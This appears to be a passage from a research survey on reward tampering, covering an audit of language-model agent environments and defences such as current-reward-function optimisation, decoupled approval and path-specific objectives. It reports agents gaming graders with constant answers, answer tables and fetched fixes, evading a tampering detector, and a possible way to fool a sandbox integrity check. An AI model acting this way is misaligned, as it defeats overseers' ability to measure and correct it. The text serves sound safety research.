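In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained teams of language-model agents in 147 environments and audited the environments throughout. They merged 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories. They first noticed many types of flaw in the agents' runs rather than in the code.

Some graders relied on data that the agents could change. One broke I4 by reading the score back from a file that an agent could have planted. A proof checker recorded only part of each definition it used, so an agent could have rewritten the rest.

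The agents had administrator rights inside their sandboxes and could replace almost any file there, including the tools that a check would use. Zarov and colleagues therefore use a server outside the sandbox to compare a current list of important files and the times they last changed with a list from setup. They rejected verifying the tools from inside the sandbox because the verification would run on the same tools. The current list still comes from tools in the sandbox, and the team concedes that an agent could fool the check by replacing several of them together. They have not seen an agent do so, and an outside log of the agents' commands would reveal it.

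I5 is harder to apply in training. Fu and colleagues fail any task with missing or malformed evidence, which makes sense for a benchmark. Zarov and colleagues warn that in training, a zero caused by a technical fault teaches the agent that its work was bad. Discarding such runs is also risky. If a broken security measure cancelled the grading, an agent could break the measure whenever it expected a low score. The graders built by Zarov's team record that failure next to the grade and continue.

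Other flaws involved no tampering. In sixteen environments, a constant answer could earn much of the score. In one, the task was to write a graphics driver, and the correct result in 93% of the visible tests of one function was an error. The three top-scoring drivers always reported an error and scored about twice as much as the best honest driver. A reward channel with this flaw could satisfy I1–I6 and the two-trace condition and still reward the wrong thing. The team changed the scoring so that constant answers earn roughly nothing.

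One environment already used a comparison between runs, which can only detect reliance on something the tester varies. Agents had to write a compiler, and the grader tested each compiler again on altered copies of the test programs to catch any that had merely stored the answers. The alterations changed only names and spacing, and one agent built a table of answers that ignored both. The table matched all 518 altered programs and scored 1,247, against 289 for the best legitimate compiler. When the team altered the programs more deeply, the table failed on 98.6% of them.

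When one route was closed, the agents often switched to another. After the team removed solutions from the code history of one environment, agents in 24 of 66 sessions fetched the original code or its fix from the internet. Those sessions had an average score of 0.58, compared with 0.05 for the rest. Zheng and colleagues' isolation figures are counts of the past exploits that each measure would have blocked, so they do not account for agents that switch routes.

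## Removing the incentive to tamper

An agent blocked from one route to an undeserved score still has the same reason to look for another, as Zarov's team found. A designer can instead change what the agent is trained to maximise, so that it gains nothing by using these routes even if they stay open. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* argues for this approach because a sufficiently capable agent may get around most barriers.

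### Causal influence diagrams

The paper works with causal influence diagrams, which show what an agent can affect and what affects its reward. A square node stands for a decision, a diamond for a reward and a round node for anything else that matters. A solid arrow means that one node may directly affect another. A dotted arrow into a decision marks information the agent has when it decides. For one step of the plant example, the solid arrows form the same two routes as before, now with the image as a separate node:

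action → plant → image → reward

action → lens → image → reward

An agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and doing so would raise its observed reward. Covering the lens over a dry plant meets both conditions. In a diagram, influencing a node can be an instrumental goal only if the node lies on a path of arrows from a decision to a reward. If the designer changes the objective so that no such path runs through the lens, an agent that maximises the new objective has no reason to influence the lens.

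An arrow means only that one thing may affect another, so a diagram can rule out an instrumental goal but cannot prove one exists. The analysis also assumes that the agent maximises the objective. A trained neural network may have learned to pursue something else, a problem the paper leaves aside.

These diagrams resemble Rushby's policies about which component may influence which, but removing a path from a diagram changes only what the agent gains, while Rushby's policies restrict what the machine can do.

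### Tampering with the function or its input

The paper divides the reward channel into the reward function, which is the code that computes the reward, and the information that code receives. An agent can tamper with either.

A small grid world illustrates tampering with the reward function. The agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designer wants diamonds there, but the code initially rewards rocks. If the agent visits a user, the user corrects the code. The agent can also step on tiles that switch the reward for rocks or diamonds between −1 and +1. An ordinary reinforcement learner sets both rewards to +1 and pushes all the rocks and diamonds into the goal area.

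Input tampering means changing how the observation depends on the features that matter for the task, beyond the range the designer intended. The definition has to mention those features. If a picture is placed between a camera and the plant it monitors, the camera still shows whatever is in front of it, so its relationship to the world as a whole hasn't changed, but its relationship to the plant has. Covering the lens this way is therefore input tampering, provided the designer has listed the plant, and not the picture, as what matters.

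### Scoring the future with today's function

Schmidhuber proposed a remedy for function tampering in 2007, while designing programs that could rewrite any part of their own code. The remedy is called current-reward-function optimisation. At step *k*, the agent

1. takes the reward function it has now, Θₖ;
2. simulates the futures that different courses of action would lead to;
3. scores every simulated state with Θₖ, even if the function would have changed by then;
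4. carries out the first action of the best course, and starts again at the next step with whatever function it then has.

An ordinary agent maximises the sum of *R*(*S*ₜ; Θₜ) over future steps *t*, where *S*ₜ is the state and Θₜ is the reward function in place at that step. The new objective is the sum of *R*(*S*ₜ; Θₖ), where *k* is the current step. Rewriting the code to always return 1 no longer helps the agent, because future states are still scored with the current function.

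The result depends on how the agent predicts its own later actions. If it takes into account that a changed reward function would change its behaviour, it has a reason to preserve the present function, even a faulty one. In the grid, this agent avoids the user and gathers rocks. An agent that instead plans as if it will always follow the present function neither avoids the user nor touches the tiles, and it gathers diamonds as intended.

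The paper states three assumptions:

- The reward function is private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If others could read the code, the agent might change it to convince them that it will cooperate.
- The reward for a state depends only on that state and the function doing the scoring, not on which function is in place at the time.
- The function carries no information about how the world will develop. Otherwise an agent might modify it to learn something from the user's reaction.

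The agent that ignores future changes to the reward function has no instrumental goal concerning the function as long as the first two conditions hold. If all three hold, the agent that anticipates changes has only one such goal, which is to preserve the function.

None of this protects the plant's camera. The grading code returns 1 for any image that looks wet, and covering the lens doesn't change the code. When the agent simulates covering the lens, it predicts a long series of wet-looking images. The current code scores each of them 1, so the agent still has the same reason to cover the lens. The method would work if the code received the plant's actual state, but the designer installed a camera because that state wasn't available.

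### Rewarding the record or the agent's beliefs

For input tampering, the paper considers a reward function that reads the whole history of actions and observations. If some deterministic policy reliably does the task, a suitable function exists, because it could give reward only while the agent follows that policy. But a designer who could write this function could usually program the policy directly. For the plant, a much simpler function is enough. It gives 1 for a wet-looking image only if the agent has never covered the lens. This writes the rule G ¬*covered* into the reward, so it has the same limits as the rule.

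Hibbard suggested basing the reward on the agent's beliefs rather than its observations. If the agent covers the lens over a dry plant, its model should still represent the plant as dry, so covering the lens earns nothing. This works only if the model represents the plant and the reward function interprets that representation correctly.

This is difficult in the plant example because agents often learn their models by predicting future observations. Covering the lens is permanent, so the camera never shows the plant again, and tracking the plant no longer helps a model predict the camera's images. In the paper's own grid example, the agent can clear fake images from its view, so the real positions of the diamonds still matter for prediction. With a moisture probe, the plant's real condition would also matter for prediction. The designer could also give reward only when the agent's beliefs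 clearly show a wet plant, which would encourage the agent to keep the lens clear.

### Asking about a different action

In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020), Uesato, Kumar and colleagues proposed a method that doesn't require the agent to simulate the future. A supervisor scores individual actions, taking their long-term consequences into account, and the agent maximises only the next score. In the ordinary version of this training, the supervisor scores the action the agent has just taken, so an action that corrupts the feedback raises its own score.

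Decoupled approval draws two actions independently from the agent's policy. The agent carries out one, and the supervisor scores the other, called the query. The score changes only the probability of the query.

Suppose the plant is dry and the agent can water it, idle, or press a button that adds 10 to the next score. The supervisor gives watering a 1 and the other actions a 0. Let *q* be the probability that the agent presses the button.

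| Action | Supervisor's score | Ordinary approval | Average score with decoupling |
|---|---|---|---|
| water | 1 | 1 | 1 + 10*q* |
| idle | 0 | 0 | 10*q* |
| press | 0 | 10 | 10*q* |

With ordinary approval, pressing the button looks best. Decoupling spreads the extra points equally over all queries, so watering keeps its 1-point lead no matter how often the agent presses the button.

The guarantee covers additive, query-independent corruption, in which the agent receives δ(*s*, *k*) + *c*(*s*′). Here δ(*s*, *k*) is the supervisor's score for query *k* in state *s*, and *c*(*s*′) is an error that depends on the next state *s*′ but not on the query. In policy-gradient training, each update is the received score times the gradient of log π(*k*), where π(*k*) is the probability of the query. Because the action and the query are independent, the error's average contribution is the average of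 *c*(*s*′) times the average of that gradient. The second average is zero because the query probabilities add up to 1. Corruption therefore does not change the expected update.

The picture over the lens falls outside this class because its error depends on the query. A supervisor who sees the plant only through the covered camera will think it is wet and score idling above watering. Uesato and colleagues consider the assumption too strong for many real settings. Their example is "self-aggrandizing" actions, which raise the score only when the query is about that same action. If the button added 10 only when the query was "press", the average score for pressing would be 10*q*, which exceeds the score for watering once *q* is above 10%. They suspect that decoupling can still work while such actions are rare, as it does in this example, but they have no proof.

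Independence can also fail because the policy changes during training, even though the action and the query are independent given the current policy. In periods when the agent often presses the button, queries about pressing are also more common, so they tend to coincide with inflated scores. In Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of each action's value, this can be enough to teach the agent to tamper. Dividing the size of each update by the query's probability corrects for this. Uesato and colleagues tested the correction in a problem with two actions, running each method 100 times. Decoupled Q-learning preferred the right action more than 80% of the time in 98 runs with the correction and 15 without it, while ordinary approval did so in none.

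### Feedback made of blocks

The main experiments used *REALab*, a simulated three-dimensional world in which feedback passes through physical objects. Two blocks store a number as the distance between them, and the agent can push or carry the blocks. Moving one corrupts the next reading, and moving the other corrupts all later ones.

In the main task, small apples were worth 1 each. Standing on a sensor unlocked a door to a large apple, which was worth 10 and ended the episode. The supervisor was a neural network that had already learned the task from secure rewards and did nothing to discourage tampering. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the number read from the blocks ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

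| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| the same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| secure rewards that bypass the blocks | 6% | 14.8 |

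Much of the improvement over ordinary reinforcement learning came from having agents maximise only the next score, before decoupling was added. These agents didn't seek out the blocks, but they did use them when collecting apples brought them close. Decoupling reduced tampering further, and with policy gradients it brought the rate down to that of the agent with secure rewards, which disturbed the blocks in 6% of episodes despite having nothing to gain from them.

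The results for the approval methods are averages over only two training runs each, though those runs differed little. The results also don't show whether people could do the supervisor's job, which is harder with decoupling because the supervisor has to judge actions that the agent never carries out.

Decoupling made little difference to tampering on a task where the supervisor had learned to avoid it. All the approval agents tampered in 1 to 3% of episodes, with or without decoupling. Decoupling did help on 1,000 small random problems whose corruption met the theorem's assumption. Decoupled policy gradient reached 80% of the supervisor's return every time, while ordinary approval did so 35% of the time.

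The penalty in the table came from a neural network trained to detect tampering. The detector caught every episode in which a separately trained agent tampered. An agent trained against the detector learned to move the blocks a little at a time, and tampered without triggering it in 46% of episodes. Tests on agents that have never faced a detector are therefore weak evidence of how well it will work as part of the reward.

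### Leaving chosen routes out of the objective

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, change the objective so that it excludes the effects an action has through a chosen part of the state. The designer marks this part as "delicate", meaning that it is hard to specify a reward for and easy to manipulate, and picks a default action. The method then scores each action by letting it affect the rest of the state as usual, but giving the delicate part the value it would have had under the default action.

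For the plant, the lens is the delicate part and idling can be the default. Starting from a dry plant and a clear lens, the next rewards are:

| Action | Plant afterwards | Lens under the default | Ordinary reward | Path-specific reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| water | wet | clear | 1 | 1 |
| idle | dry | clear | 0 | 0 |
| cover | dry | clear | 1 | 0 |

Covering the lens no longer earns anything, and the designer doesn't have to define the intended reward or list the ways of obstructing a camera. But the designer needs a model that separates the plant from the lens. Over more than one step, the calculation combines the plant from one course of events with the lens from another, so experiments generally cannot determine these effects, but a simulator can. To set the lens, the designer can simulate a trusted default policy, use a rule for how the lens changes by itself, or freeze it.

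An agent without an incentive to tamper may still exploit an accident. In one of the paper's examples, an agent is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path earns 1. A short path earns 10, but a person blocks it, and the agent can push the person into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and takes the short path. An agent that scores its actions as if the person's position could not change takes the long path. But if 10% of its actions are random, it sometimes pushes the person by accident and then chooses the short path.

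Farquhar and colleagues consider that flexibility often desirable, but it would be disastrous for the plant. If the method freezes the lens at its current value and the agent accidentally covers it, the frozen value is "covered" from then on. Every course of action then earns 1, so the agent has no reason to water. Freezing the lens at its clear starting value avoids this because the agent's score then depends on what a clear camera would have shown.

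An agent that ignores the lens also ignores damage to it. Suppose again that watering can splash the lens and the agent can wipe it. A path-specific agent has no incentive to avoid splashing the lens or to wipe it, so without a shield it may leave the drops there. This example lacks what Farquhar and colleagues call stability, which requires that the delicate part be unlikely to come to harm when nobody is trying to manipulate it. They consider stability hard to prove.

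Their simulation of a content recommender lacks it. Users become more interested in whatever the system shows them, and the researchers treated those preferences as delicate. Removing the incentive slowed the drift in preferences without much loss of accuracy, but didn't stop it, and even random recommendations caused some drift.

### Objectives and guarantees

None of these methods removes a trace from the open system. The agent can still cover the lens, so the plant's channel still violates the two-trace condition, and an exploring agent may find the violation by chance. Glare and yesterday's picture also still corrupt the reward. *REALab* reports no principled way to distinguish active tampering from a failure to keep the feedback working, so it recommends comparing an agent's corruption and performance with those of a baseline.

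A shield, by contrast, blocks *cover* whether or not the agent has a reason to use it, but it protects only against the tampering routes that its model includes. The two approaches can be combined, and an objective that doesn't reward tampering would give the agent less reason to look for ways around the shield.

Some of the methods nevertheless rely on comparisons similar to the one in the two-trace condition. The table also includes the counterfactual reward function, another proposal from the tampering literature, which applies when people update the reward function during training. The agent maximises the reward function that people would have arrived at if the agent had followed a fixed, safe policy.

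| Method | What it relies on | Comparison between runs |
|---|---|---|
| current-reward-function optimisation | today's function, held fixed | none |
| history-based reward | the record of one run | none |
| belief-based reward | the agent's model of the current state | none |
| decoupled approval | a query independent of the action taken | none, but it requires statistical independence |
| counterfactual reward function | the function a safe policy would have led to | the actual run and a hypothetical one |
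| path-specific objective with a default policy | the lens as the default would have left it | the run under evaluation and the default run |

Farquhar and colleagues treat several of these as versions of their method. In their terms, current-reward-function optimisation freezes the delicate part, while decoupled approval takes its default from a second sample of the agent's policy. The second sample only ensures that, on average, corruption favours no query over another, and does not reconstruct what would have happened in a particular run. This is closer to probabilistic noninterference than to the two-trace condition.

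The path-specific objective comes closest to the two-trace condition, but it holds the lens fixed instead of the plant and lets the agent earn whatever reward results from changing the plant. Neither comparison tests whether this reward is correct. If "wet" and "dry" are swapped in the grading code, an agent with a path-specific objective will keep the plant dry.
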